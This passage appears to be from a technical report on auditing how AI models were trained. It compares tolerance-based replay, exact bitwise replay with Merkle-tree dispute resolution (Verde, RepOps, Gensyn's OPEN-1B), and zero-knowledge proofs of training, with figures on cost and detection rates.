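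Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect backdoors or copyright violations. Better measurements of the noise in honest runs would let an auditor detect smaller additions. But replay with a tolerance can't detect an addition whose effect on the weights is smaller than that noise.

### SciCheck

SciCheck, published in November 2026, measures how often an approximate audit gives the wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues designed it for scientists who check each other's models. They tested it on three kinds of neural network with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. One classifies particle-physics data, one distinguishes cats from dogs, and one compresses and reconstructs handwritten digits.

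The trainer first publishes the data, network design and settings. The auditor trains a reference model with the same design and settings, on part of the data, and then checks the trainer's run in two layers:

1. For each training step, the trainer reports about 15 statistics, such as the loss and the size of the gradient. Software calibrated on the auditor's own run looks for abnormal patterns.
2. After the trainer has committed to the checkpoints, the auditor replays ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each.

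The error in the second layer is the distance between the replayed and recorded endpoints, divided by how far the weights moved in the replay. The tolerance is ten times the largest error the auditor finds when replaying segments of the reference run, or 0.0001 if that is larger.

SciCheck rejected every run in which the trainer had reversed the signs of some gradients or corrupted part of the training data. It did less well when the trainer had skipped the end of training and invented the rest of the record. It accepted 31–47% of runs with 10% invented, depending on the type of network, 2–4% of runs with 30% invented, and none with 50% invented. It rejected 4.4% of honest runs for the network that distinguishes cats from dogs and none for the other two networks.

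Detection depended mostly on replay. The statistics did not help detect invented records, which looked about as normal as honest ones. The trainer also supplies the statistics and could copy them from an honest run.

A calibrated tolerance can also become loose. For the cat-and-dog classifier, which uses some GPU operations that aren't repeatable, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84 depending on the reference run. At 0.84, a segment could pass even if its recorded endpoint was off by 84% of the distance the weights had moved. One segment passed although the trainer had computed only 35 of its 50 steps.

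The networks in these tests were far smaller than a large language model. The largest version of Llama 3 has 810,000 times as many weights as the largest network tested. The networks fit on one GPU, so the tests didn't involve different cluster layouts or runs that lose machines and resume. Of the three medium-sized networks, one took 25 seconds to train and the other two took about seven.

The method would also take too long at that scale. The auditor trains a full reference model, so checking a run took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as training it again. The ten replays took less than 1.5 seconds, so an auditor of a large model might do only the replays. The auditor could then calibrate the tolerance by replaying the same segment several times, as Choi and colleagues did. This would measure the noise on the auditor's machines, but not a consistent difference between those machines and the trainer's.

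### How many segments to replay

Suppose a share *s* of the segments is false and the auditor picks segments at random. Each pick lands on a true segment with probability 1 − *s*. The chance that *k* picks all miss the false ones is (1 − *s*)ᵏ, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

For a 95% chance, (1 − *s*)ᵏ must be at most 0.05, so *k* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *s*), or roughly 3/*s*. The auditor needs 29 checks if 10% of the segments are false and 299 if 1% are false.

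The formula assumes that a false segment always fails when the auditor replays it. If it fails only half the time because the tolerance is loose, the auditor has to replace *s* with *s*/2 and needs 59 checks instead of 29 to find a run with 10% false segments.

More checks also make an honest trainer more likely to fail at least one. The last column of this table assumes that one honest segment in 1,000 exceeds the tolerance.

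| Share of segments that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of detection | Chance that an honest run fails at least one check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3% |
| 1% | 299 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 95% |

An auditor who makes 299 checks therefore needs a tolerance that honest segments almost never exceed, which makes small changes harder to detect.

Random checks are unlikely to find a single altered segment unless the auditor checks most of the run. If a run has 10,000 segments and the auditor checks *k* different ones, the chance of finding the altered segment is *k*/10,000. That is about 0.3% with 29 checks and 3% with 299. A 95% chance requires 9,500 checks, which is almost as much work as repeating the whole training run.

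The auditor can improve the odds of detection by running tests that take little compute on every segment, then replaying the suspicious segments and a few random ones, as Choi and colleagues recommend. This helps when the weights change unusually in the altered segment or the model has memorised the declared text poorly, but a hundred extra documents might cause neither.

Large runs may also have too few checkpoints. The K2-Horizon team kept only enough for its flagship model to divide all of pre-training into about 90 segments. If nine segments were false, an auditor would have to replay 25, or 28% of the run, for a 95% chance of finding a false one. Choi and colleagues suggest that the trainer could instead rerun a chosen segment on its own cluster and save checkpoints more often, so that the auditor only has to replay a short part of it. Without run-to-run determinism, however, the rerun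 won't end exactly at the original checkpoint, so the auditor also needs a tolerance for comparing the two.

The formula is valid only if the trainer can't predict which segments will be checked. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a trainer who sees the selections during the run will know when the last selected segment has passed and can make up the rest of the run. The auditor should therefore select the segments after the trainer has committed to the whole run, or decide at random, independently for each segment, whether to check it. The auditor also has to confirm that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends with the released model. Otherwise the trainer could present the checkpoints of one run and release the model from another.

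### What a silent fault does to a tolerance test

Silent data corruption fails a tolerance test only if it moves the weights far enough.

The worst gradient error that Ma and colleagues measured in a single step was 5.1%. Suppose an error of this size occurs once in a segment of 100 steps, and the optimizer moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. If all the steps point in the same direction, the error is 5.1% of one step, or about 0.05% of the total movement. If the steps point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel and the total movement is only about ten steps long, so the error is about 0.5%. Either error would pass a 1% tolerance unless Adam's rescaling or the remaining steps magnified it.

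Averaging with the gradients of healthy machines would reduce the error further. But if a fault recurs at every step, its errors can add up over the segment and exceed the tolerance.

A very wrong number inside the model doesn't necessarily mean a very wrong gradient. The faulty node whose values were off by a factor of trillions had a gradient error of at most 1.7% in a separate test. This may be because the correct values were close to zero, which would make even a small error huge in comparison.

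Other large errors do reach the gradient. Even with gradient clipping, the cluster then loses roughly one step's worth of training, or takes a step in the wrong direction. By the same reasoning as before, this would shift the endpoint of a 100-step segment by between 1% and 10%, which an auditor using a 1% tolerance would probably detect.

A fault can also change only a few weights by a large amount, and the Euclidean distance may hide this. Suppose a model has a billion weights and rounding changes each by 0.000001. The distance is then about 0.032. If a fault also changes one weight by 0.01, the distance rises only to 0.033, but the largest difference in any single weight becomes 10,000 times as large. An auditor should therefore set a tolerance for the largest single difference as well.

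For an honest trainer with a slightly faulty GPU, a tolerance test is thus much fairer than a hash comparison. But if the run passes, the auditor can't tell whether the small remaining difference came from rounding, a faulty chip or undeclared data.

At ByteDance's rate of incidents, about one in 35 half-hour segments would contain a fault on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. If only the faults with visible effects, a sixth of the total, exceed the tolerance, about one in 210 honest segments would fail. An honest trainer would then have a 13% chance of failing at least one of 29 checks, and a 76% chance with 299. The real figures should be lower, because trainers usually notice visible failures and redo the affected steps.

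## Can an auditor replay a run exactly and find the first wrong step?

If the trainer and the auditor can produce identical bits, they can find the first wrong step in a run of 100,000 by comparing about 17 pairs of hashes. A judge can then settle the dispute by rerunning that one step. Researchers have demonstrated this on small models, and the company Gensyn has trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights so that outsiders can replay the training exactly. A silent hardware fault doesn't ruin the audit if the auditor starts each replay from a state the trainer recorded.

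### Finding the first disagreement

Suppose the trainer and the auditor both run the same eight steps, and each hashes the weights and optimizer state after every step. Each party then builds a Merkle tree by joining neighbouring hashes into pairs and hashing each pair, which turns eight hashes into four. Repeating this gives two hashes, then one, called the root. A change in any of the eight states changes the root, so the trainer commits to the whole run by publishing the root.

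If the two roots differ, the parties compare the hashes one level down. Suppose a run has eight steps and they agree on the hash for steps 1–4, so the first disagreement must be in steps 5–8. They disagree on the hash for steps 5–6 but agree on the hash for step 5, so the first disagreement is at step 6. Each comparison halves the number of steps left, so three comparisons are enough for eight steps and 17 for 131,072.

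The trainer and the auditor both accept the state after step 5. The judge loads that state, runs step 6 and sees whose hash is right. This doesn't require a large cluster. The judge can rule against either side, so an auditor can't damage a trainer with a false accusation. Srivastava and colleagues adapted this procedure from a "verification game" for blockchains. In their version, a trainer who refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit.

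The search saves work for the judge but not for the auditor, who has to repeat the whole run to build a tree for comparison. It also requires both parties' arithmetic to be identical. If their GPUs round one number differently at step 1, the search ends there and leaves the other 99,999 steps unchecked.

### Recording how each number was rounded

Srivastava and colleagues got different GPUs to produce the same results by having the trainer record some of its rounding decisions. The trainer and the auditor both calculate in 64 bits and round to 32 bits after each layer, in the forward and backward passes. Differences between GPUs mostly affect the last digits of the 64-bit numbers, so rounding usually removes them.

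Rounding fails to remove the difference between two results when they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. Suppose the trainer and auditor round to whole numbers. The trainer's GPU gets 2.4999 and rounds down to 2, while the auditor's gets 2.5001 and rounds up to 3. If the trainer has recorded "down", the auditor can copy that decision and also get 2.

Copying every rounding decision would cause new errors. If the trainer gets 3.0001 and the auditor gets 2.9999, both should round to 3. The trainer reaches 3 by rounding down, but an auditor who also rounded down would get 2. The trainer therefore records "ignore" for any result close to a number that the smaller format can store, and "up" or "down" only for results nearer a rounding boundary.

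Srivastava and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier with 23 million weights, which they trained from scratch, and on a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights, which they fine-tuned on Shakespeare. They used three types of NVIDIA GPU, and every pairing of trainer and auditor produced identical weights. When they rounded without the recorded decisions, the models diverged.

The trainer needed 1.2 to 1.4 times the usual training time, and the auditor needed 1.3 to 1.7 times. The compressed records took about 20 megabytes per step for GPT-2 and 96 megabytes per step for the image classifier. Saving GPT-2's full state at every step would have taken about 140 times as much space.

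These records would still be enormous for a large run. The GPT-2 steps used only 512 tokens each, so the trainer stored about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, 400 billion tokens would need about 16 petabytes, and a model with more or wider layers would need more. Almost all of this storage is wasted, because the auditor corrected only about 20 to 25 numbers per step, out of tens or hundreds of millions of recorded decisions. But nobody knows in advance which decisions will matter.

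The records also give a dishonest trainer some room to cheat. If the trainer knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can predict which results will fall near a rounding boundary and choose the rounding that leads to the model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, because every model the trainer could reach this way still comes from the declared data and settings. An auditor who suddenly had to make thousands of corrections in one step would also have good reason to be suspicious.

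### Narrowing the dispute to one operation

For a large model, even one step may be too much for the judge to rerun. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) describes a system from Gensyn that narrows a dispute to one operation within a step, such as a single matrix multiplication. Gensyn wants to let people train models on a network of strangers' GPUs, so customers must be able to check the results. The customer gives the same job to two or more parties. If their answers differ and at least one party did the job correctly, the judge will accept the correct answer.

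Verde first looks for the step. Hashing the state of a model with eight billion weights took about 15 seconds in the researchers' test, which is a lot to add to every step. Each party therefore saves only *N* evenly spaced checkpoints during the run. If there is a dispute, the parties compare all *N* hashes, go back to the last checkpoint they agree on, and rerun the next stretch with *N* new checkpoints inside it. They repeat this until they reach a single step. The share of the run that each party has to repeat is

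1/*N* + 1/*N*² + 1/*N*³ + … = 1/(*N* − 1).

With 20 checkpoints, that is 5.3% of the run, and four rounds are enough for 100,000 steps. With 100 checkpoints, it is about 1% and three rounds are enough, but each party has to store five times as much. Storing the eight-billion-weight model's weights then takes 3.2 terabytes instead of 640 gigabytes.

Verde then lists every operation in the disputed step, from the forward pass to the optimizer update, in a fixed order. Each entry includes the type of operation, where its inputs came from, and hashes of its inputs and outputs. The parties compare their lists to find the first entry that differs. What the judge does next depends on the difference:

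- If the parties disagree about which operation comes next, the judge checks the declared design of the model.
- If they disagree about an input, the judge traces it to its origin. It may come from the starting checkpoint, where a short chain of hashes in the Merkle tree proves what the value was, or from an earlier operation whose output both parties have already accepted.
- If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the judge runs that operation.

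Arun and colleagues estimate that checking one operation takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model. The judge can also split a big matrix multiplication into pieces that need only dozens of megabytes of memory.

Verde gets identical bits by using a library called RepOps, which fixes the order of addition. In a matrix multiplication, RepOps lets the GPU calculate different entries of the result at the same time, since they don't depend on each other, but makes it add up the products within each entry one after another. Neither party has to record rounding decisions.

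In tests with 32-bit numbers, RepOps increased the training time of a Llama model with one billion weights by 67% on an A100 GPU and 374% on an older T4. Smaller models often slowed down more, because they give the GPU fewer separate entries to work on. This version of RepOps guaranteed identical results only for programs on a single GPU, so it could not cover a large training run. Gensyn has since used both systems commercially in Judge, its product for verifiable evaluations, as *Verde Verification System In Production* describes.

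### OPEN-1B

Gensyn extended RepOps to a cluster for OPEN-1B, a model it released in September 2026. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens of public web pages, code, and scientific and mathematical text. The run took 80,957 steps on six machines with eight H100 GPUs each. Training ran for 27.8 days over a 29.5-day period.

The system hashed the batches, weights, optimizer state and gradients at every step. Gensyn published the hashes, the data, the training code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. It also released a program that replays steps on NVIDIA GPUs, CPUs or Apple computers.

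To replay a cluster's work on one device, the auditor has to process the same text in the same order. OPEN-1B's data forms a single stream of numbered windows, each 4,097 tokens long. The random seed and the list of source files determine what each window contains, regardless of the number of GPUs. With *R* GPUs, window *m* goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder when *m* is divided by *R*. For example, window 60 goes to GPU 12 on a 48-GPU cluster and to GPU 4 on an eight-GPU cluster. A single device processes all the windows.

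The device must also add the gradients in the cluster's order. It takes the place of each of the 48 GPUs in turn, calculates that GPU's share of the gradient, and adds the shares of the eight GPUs in each machine in ascending order. If *g*₀ to *g*₅ are the averages for the six machines, it combines them as

((*g*₀ + *g*₁) + (*g*₂ + *g*₃)) + (*g*₄ + *g*₅).

The device can do each addition as soon as both parts are ready, so it never has to hold all six gradients in memory.

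RepOps had to make some less obvious choices to get the same bits on such different hardware. Apple's GPUs turn subnormal numbers into zero, so RepOps does the same on every chip. Random-number generators differ between manufacturers, so RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. Division can also give a different last digit, because an ordinary processor divides by 48, for example, while an NVIDIA GPU multiplies by a rounded value of 1/48. RepOps therefore uses the multiplication method on both.

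Most of OPEN-1B's matrix multiplications use eight-bit integers and add the products as 32-bit integers. Integer addition doesn't round, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result unless the total gets too big for the format. The rest of the model uses floating-point numbers and needs a fixed order.

### What exact replay cost

Donaghy and colleagues compared OPEN-1B's software with an optimised bfloat16 PyTorch version of the same model. OPEN-1B's software was 6.8 times slower on one machine and 5.2 times slower on six. These figures exclude hashing, which took about six seconds per step. The last column of the table includes hashing time only for OPEN-1B, since ordinary training doesn't hash every step.

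| Machines | PyTorch, tokens per second | OPEN-1B without hashing | Times slower | OPEN-1B with hashing | Times slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 6.8 | 40,000 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 534,000 | 82,700 | 6.5 | 74,900 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 923,000 | 159,700 | 5.8 | 132,700 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 5.2 | 169,400 | 6.7 |

At the PyTorch version's speed on six machines, 400 billion tokens would have taken about four days instead of 27.8.

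The gap narrows with more machines mainly because PyTorch spends a growing share of its time waiting for the cluster's slow network. On a faster network, the gap would probably stay closer to the one-machine figure. Some of the slowdown looks avoidable. Donaghy and colleagues calculated the hashes on CPUs and expect that moving this work to the GPUs would remove nearly all of the six seconds. CertiSum's arithmetic takes less computation, which suggests that exact matrix multiplication needn't be this slow either.

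OPEN-1B is also a worse model than the PyTorch version. After 400 billion tokens, its training loss was about 0.2 nats higher, which means it assigns the correct next token about 18% less probability on average (e^−0.2 ≈ 0.82). OPEN-1B's loss on held-out text fell by about as much over the last seven-eighths of training, from 50 billion to 400 billion tokens.

The eight-bit numbers probably caused the gap, because adding in a fixed order shouldn't make a model systematically worse. But Donaghy and colleagues used eight-bit numbers because their reproducible bfloat16 version was about 1.6 times slower still. A trainer with a bigger budget could have kept bfloat16 and probably avoided most of the gap.

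### How much of the run has anyone checked?

Anyone can check OPEN-1B, but at the speed measured on one machine, a single H100 would need nearly two and a half years to replay the whole run. A typical step would take about 15 minutes. Most consumer devices would be slower.

Donaghy and colleagues therefore propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. Covering every step matters because random checks rarely find a single altered one. The published checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so someone who wants to check step 12,357 has to start from checkpoint 12,300 and replay 57 steps. Replaying a whole 100-step segment would take an H100 about 25 hours, and there are about 810 segments.

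There appears to be no public count of the steps outsiders have checked. A count of successful checks would also depend on volunteers' honesty, since they could report success without doing the work. A reported mismatch is much stronger evidence, because anyone can replay the same segment and confirm it.

Engineering problems interrupted Gensyn's run six times, and each time it restarted from the latest checkpoint and repeated some steps. Gensyn compared the hashes of those steps with the earlier ones to validate the restart. With checkpoints 100 steps apart, this covers at most about 600 steps, or 0.7% of the run. Rhyner and colleagues point out that Gensyn doesn't report a replay on a different number of GPUs, the kind an outside auditor would normally run.

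Another limitation is that RepOps is "proprietary", as Donaghy and colleagues say in their conclusion. The trainer and the auditor both use this library, so a mistake or a hidden instruction in it could affect both in the same way, and the hashes would still match. Auditors could trust the result more if they could inspect and compile the library themselves. Better still, someone could write a second library from a published specification. If it produced the same bits, a hidden instruction in RepOps would be very unlikely.

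The chain of hashes covers only the run that led to the released model. It leaves out at least one earlier attempt, which Gensyn abandoned after the gradients began to grow.

### What one silent fault does to the chain

Suppose a GPU miscalculates once at step *f* of an *n*-step run, and nobody notices. The trainer honestly records the resulting state and continues from it. What the auditor sees depends on where the replay starts.

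A toy model with a single weight shows the difference. At each step, the trainer doubles the weight and adds a number from the data. The weight starts at 1, and at step 2 the chip computes 12 instead of 11.

| Step | Number added | Recorded weight | Replay from the very beginning | Replay from the previous recorded weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5, match | 5, match |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 11, mismatch | 11, mismatch |
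| 3 | 2 | 26 | 24, mismatch | 26, match |
| 4 | 4 | 56 | 52, mismatch | 56, match |

An auditor who recomputes everything from the beginning gets the correct weight at step 2, so that weight and every later one differ from the trainer's. In a real run of *n* steps with a fault at step *f*, *n* − *f* + 1 hashes would fail to match. For a fault at step 1,000 of OPEN-1B, that would be 79,958 hashes.

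A binary search would still find step 1,000, and the judge would confirm that the trainer's result was wrong. But the auditor would learn nothing about the 79,957 steps after it. The auditor wouldn't catch a trainer who used undeclared documents at step 50,000, because the hashes there would differ anyway.

If the auditor starts each step from the state the trainer recorded just before it, only step *f* fails. In symbols, let *Wₜ* be the recorded state after step *t*, *Bₜ* the batch, and *F* the correct calculation for one step. The auditor checks whether

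*Wₜ* = *F*(*Wₜ*₋₁, *Bₜ*).

If the hardware calculated step *t* correctly, replaying it from the recorded weights *Wₜ*₋₁ reproduces the recorded *Wₜ*, even if *Wₜ*₋₁ contains the effects of an earlier error. If only one step was faulty, the auditor can therefore reproduce every other step, although the final model isn't the one the declared recipe should have produced.

Replaying a step exactly requires the full state before it, which can't be reconstructed from a hash. OPEN-1B has a hash for every step but a public checkpoint only for every hundredth. If a fault occurred at step 12,357, an auditor replaying from checkpoint 12,300 would match every hash through step 12,356 and none from step 12,357 through step 12,400. The next segment would start from the recorded checkpoint 12,400, and its hashes would match again.

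The auditor couldn't check the 43 steps after the fault, because they wouldn't have the corrupted state those steps started from. The trainer is unlikely to have saved that state if nobody noticed the fault, and probably couldn't recreate it, since the defective GPU might not make the same error again.

Each of OPEN-1B's six machines holds a full copy of the model, divided among its eight GPUs. If one machine miscalculates an update after all six have combined their gradients, its copy will differ from the others, and the machine will contribute gradients computed from the wrong weights at every later step. An auditor who assumes the six copies are identical could find mismatches at all of those steps, even though the hardware made only one error. Comparing hashes of the copies during training, as Poolside does, would catch this.

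### Who loses the dispute?

Verde treats the party with the wrong result as dishonest, so an honest trainer with a faulty GPU would lose the dispute. Verde also requires the trainer to rerun the disputed stretch with more checkpoints. If the trainer's GPUs calculate correctly this time, the new final hash won't match the one the trainer committed to earlier.

The auditor's hardware can also fail, but this is easier to deal with because the auditor can repeat the replay on another machine and see whether the mismatch disappears. Arun and colleagues warn that parties using the same data centre may have related faults. If a shared faulty machine gave both parties the same wrong result, the judge would have no disagreement to investigate.

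Narrowing the dispute to one operation gives some evidence about the cause. If the trainer's record contains a batch that isn't from the declared data, a multiplication error can't explain it. If both sides agree on an operation's inputs and the trainer's output is wrong, the cause could be a defective chip or a dishonest trainer. A dishonest trainer could calculate an extra gradient from undeclared documents, add it to the total and record the result as the output of an ordinary addition. The judge would find a wrong sum, as with a hardware fault.

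### A GPU that keeps making errors

Suppose a defective GPU corrupts each step with a probability of 1% and stays in the cluster for 10,000 steps, corrupting about 100 of them. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, each of the 100 segments between checkpoints has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing at least one corrupted step, so around 63 segments will fail.

With a hash for every step, the auditor can still confirm the steps before the first error in each segment, which are about 63% of all steps in this example. The other 37% remain unchecked, although only 1% of the steps are wrong. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the unchecked share falls to about 5%, but the trainer has to store ten times as many checkpoints. If the GPU corrupts every step, every segment fails, and even a full checkpoint after each step doesn't help.

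A binary search over the whole run is even less suitable, because it finds only the first error. To find the next one, the parties would have to restart from the trainer's recorded state after that error and build new trees. Finding 100 errors would take 100 searches.

Treating a corrupted step as an isolated exception therefore works best if the trainer finds defective GPUs quickly.

### Has OPEN-1B tested any of this?

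It is unlikely that OPEN-1B had a silent fault at all. Its 48 GPUs trained for 27.8 days, which is about 32,000 GPU-hours. At ByteDance's rate of one detected incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, the expected number is

32,000 / 1,900,000 ≈ 0.02.

The chance of at least one incident would be a little under 2%, with about one incident expected in every 60 runs of this size. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs uses as many GPU-hours as one such run in 20 minutes.

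The rate for OPEN-1B could easily be different, because this run used unusual kernels and reached only about 5% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed. A rate ten times as high would still give only a 16% chance of an incident.

OPEN-1B is therefore good evidence that a trainer can record a run in a form that outsiders can replay. It tells us very little about whether auditors could use such a record to find errors caused by defective chips. Gensyn could test this by deliberately corrupting a few steps of a small run and asking auditors to find them, but Donaghy and colleagues don't report having tried it.

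## Can cryptographic proofs or trusted hardware replace replay?

Cryptographic proofs can replace replay for small models and for short fine-tuning runs on larger ones. With current methods, proving a frontier run would take over a thousand times as much GPU time as the training. Trusted hardware adds far less work, and researchers have used it to attest the fine-tuning of a model with eight billion weights. But its signatures don't show that the chips calculated correctly, so an auditor still has to replay the run to check that.

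### What the trainer proves

In a zero-knowledge proof of training, the trainer publishes commitments to a dataset *D* and a set of weights *W*, then proves that

*W* = Train(*D*),

where Train is a publicly stated algorithm. *ZKBoost* (2026), which presents such a proof for decision trees, gives the properties it needs. An honest trainer can always produce a proof that passes. A trainer who doesn't know a dataset and model that fit the claim has almost no chance of producing one. The auditor learns nothing about the data or the weights except that the claim is true.

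Similar proofs exist for a finished model's answers. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography in AI, explains that training is much harder to prove because it takes far more computation, often involves random choices, and proceeds in steps that each depend on the one before.

### Turning a step into equations

The trainer first has to express each training step as equations between whole numbers. For example, a model might have one weight, 1.50, which it multiplies by the input to make a prediction. The input is 1.25, the correct answer is 1.00, and the learning rate is 0.1. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is the error times the input.

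Multiplying everything by 100 gives a weight of 150, an input of 125 and an answer of 100. A product of two such numbers is 100 times too large, so the rule is to divide it by 100 and round down. The step becomes:

- prediction: 150 × 125 = 100 × 187 + 50
- error: 187 − 100 = 87
- gradient: 87 × 125 = 100 × 108 + 75
- update: 108 = 10 × 10 + 8, so the new weight is 150 − 10 = 140

The trainer also proves that each remainder (50, 75 and 8) is at least zero and smaller than its divisor. Only one set of values satisfies all of these conditions, so the new weight must be 1.40.

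This removes the ambiguity that complicates replay. The equations specify every rounding, and whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. The result therefore doesn't depend on the layout or the chip manufacturer.

Functions such as exponentials don't fit into simple equations. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses public tables with 65,536 entries each, and the trainer proves that each input and its output appear together in a table. If an input to an exponential is too large for one table, the method splits it into five parts, looks up each part and multiplies the results.

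### Checking without redoing the work

The auditor can check a matrix multiplication C = AB with a variant of the checksum that detects faulty chips. That checksum compares the row sums of C with A(B**1**), so it misses two errors in the same row that cancel out. For example, if a row of C should be (43, 50) and the trainer reports (47, 46), the check still passes because both rows add up to 93.

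The variant replaces the column of ones with random numbers that the trainer can't predict. With 2 and 5, the correct row gives 2×43 + 5×50 = 336 and the false row gives 2×47 + 5×46 = 324. Proof systems calculate modulo a large prime *p* and pick the random numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, so a wrong matrix passes with a probability of at most 1/*p*. In Liao and colleagues' system, *p* is about 2²⁵⁴.

The auditor isn't allowed to see the matrices, so most of these systems use a related method called sumcheck. The trainer commits to the matrices in a form that lets it reveal a single random combination of their entries and prove that it is correct. Each round of sumcheck halves the number of terms in a sum, so a sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds. The trainer can derive the random numbers from a hash of the proof so far, which makes the proof a file that anyone can check without contacting the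 trainer.

### Joining the steps

Checking a proof is a computation, so the trainer can turn the check into equations too. With this technique, called recursion, the proof for step 2 shows that step 2 is correct and that the proof for step 1 passes. The proof for step 3 shows that step 3 is correct and that the proof for step 2 passes, and so on. The last proof then covers the whole run but is no longer than the others.

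*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes Kaizen, a system that uses recursion. In a test on an image classifier with 10 million weights, each training step took 22 minutes to prove, even though it used only 16 images. The proof was 1.36 megabytes and took about a tenth of a second to check, however many steps it covered. Srivastava and colleagues calculated that their replay method was about 220 times as efficient as Kaizen on a similar network.

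### The largest proofs so far

*zkDL* (2023) had already described a faster system for a network of about the same size. According to Liu and Sharma, it took less than a second per update. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) took 70 seconds per step to prove the training of a 12-million-weight recurrent network, an older type of language model that processes text in sequence.

Proofs for much larger models cover only a kind of fine-tuning called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to some of them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the correction can be the product of a 4,096 × 8 matrix and an 8 × 4,096 matrix, so the trainer adjusts about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

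*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines LoRA with recursion. A step with 2,048 tokens takes 16.8 seconds to prove, or 31.2 seconds if the LoRA correction is twice as large. At those speeds, proving 10,000 steps would take about two to four days. Liao and colleagues used models with up to 13 billion weights but processed only one text sample per step. They also didn't use recursion, so each step has its own proof.

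| System | Model | Time to prove one step | Size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | Image classifier, 10 million weights | 22 minutes | 1.36 MB for the whole run | 0.10 seconds |
| Li and Fan | Recurrent network, 12 million weights | 70 seconds | 0.17 MB for the whole run | 0.02 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Language model, LoRA only | 17–31 seconds | 4.1 MB for the whole run | 0.18 seconds |
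| Liao and colleagues | Language model, 13 billion weights, LoRA only | 249 seconds, plus 554 for commitments | 233 MB of commitments per step | 3.7 seconds per step |

A LoRA proof shows how the trainer changed an existing model but not how anyone trained that model in the first place.

*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a trained model should be close to the best possible solution, rather than proving the training steps. This makes sense for simple models with a single best solution, but a large neural network can reach about the same loss with many different sets of weights.

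Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider full training proofs impractical for large language models. In their system, zkLLMPoT, the trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then picks some text, and the trainer proves the model's loss on it. For a model with 13 billion weights, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove. An auditor could use this to test whether the model has memorised a particular passage, without seeing the weights. But despite the "proof of training" in its name, zkLLMPoT doesn't show how the trainer produced the weights.

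### How far away is a frontier run?

The 13-billion-weight result gives a rough idea of the gap. Training the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion weights, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At the usual rate of about six operations per weight per token, that is about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 7.6 billion samples of 2,048 tokens.

Suppose that Liao and colleagues' sample was also 2,048 tokens long and that proving time grows in proportion to the number of weights. Their 803 seconds on one A100 GPU then become

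803 × (405 / 13) × 7.6 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds,

or about 53 billion GPU-hours. A cluster of 16,384 such GPUs would need about 370 years.

This is probably too optimistic. Ordinary training needs gradients for the weights that LoRA freezes, and LoRA skips them. Shorter samples would widen the gap, while newer GPUs would narrow it by a small factor. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) quotes a much higher estimate from other researchers, that proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

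Besides being slow, these systems prove whole-number arithmetic, while most large runs use floating-point numbers such as bfloat16. If a trainer ran the job in bfloat16 and then proved a whole-number version, the proof would cover a different computation with different final weights. The trainer would have to train with whole-number arithmetic, which may make the model worse, as eight-bit training probably did for Gensyn's OPEN-1B.

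### Proving samples of the original arithmetic

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs actually did. They would split each number into its sign, exponent and mantissa, all of which are whole numbers, and write equations for how the chip multiplies, adds and rounds. They estimate that one multiplication and addition takes about 90 equations.

At that rate, a single matrix multiplication in Llama 3 would take about 5 × 10¹³ equations. They assume that 1,024 GPUs can prove a billion equations per second, so proving them would take about 14 hours. A training step contains thousands of such multiplications.

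They therefore propose checking only a sample. During training, the trainer publishes hashes of some of the intermediate results. The auditor later picks a step and 4,605 random entries from most of its matrix products, and the trainer proves that those entries are correct. If 1% of a matrix's entries were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. A whole step would take about seven hours to prove on 1,024 GPUs and cost about $14,000, assuming a batch of only 2,048 tokens. Real batches are hundreds or thousands of times larger, and the sums used to compute each weight gradient grow with batch size.

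The trainer has to recreate the intermediate results bit for bit when challenged, so the method needs run-to-run determinism. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that determinism slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% on eight GPUs, and by more with tensor parallelism. They put the trainer's total overhead at 2–10%, and the proofs for a 100,000-step run at about 0.3% of the training budget. But only ten steps would get a full proof, and most of the others would get a partial check or none.

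The word "possible" in the paper's title is a forecast. As of June 2026, when the paper was written, nobody had produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass of a full language model in ordinary floating-point numbers. The paper calls this the riskiest part of the plan and estimates that a working prototype would take about three years.

### What trusted hardware signs

Confidential computing uses trusted execution environments to protect a job while it runs. On recent servers, the environment can be an entire virtual machine and can include GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory, its connection to the GPUs, and the connections between GPUs.

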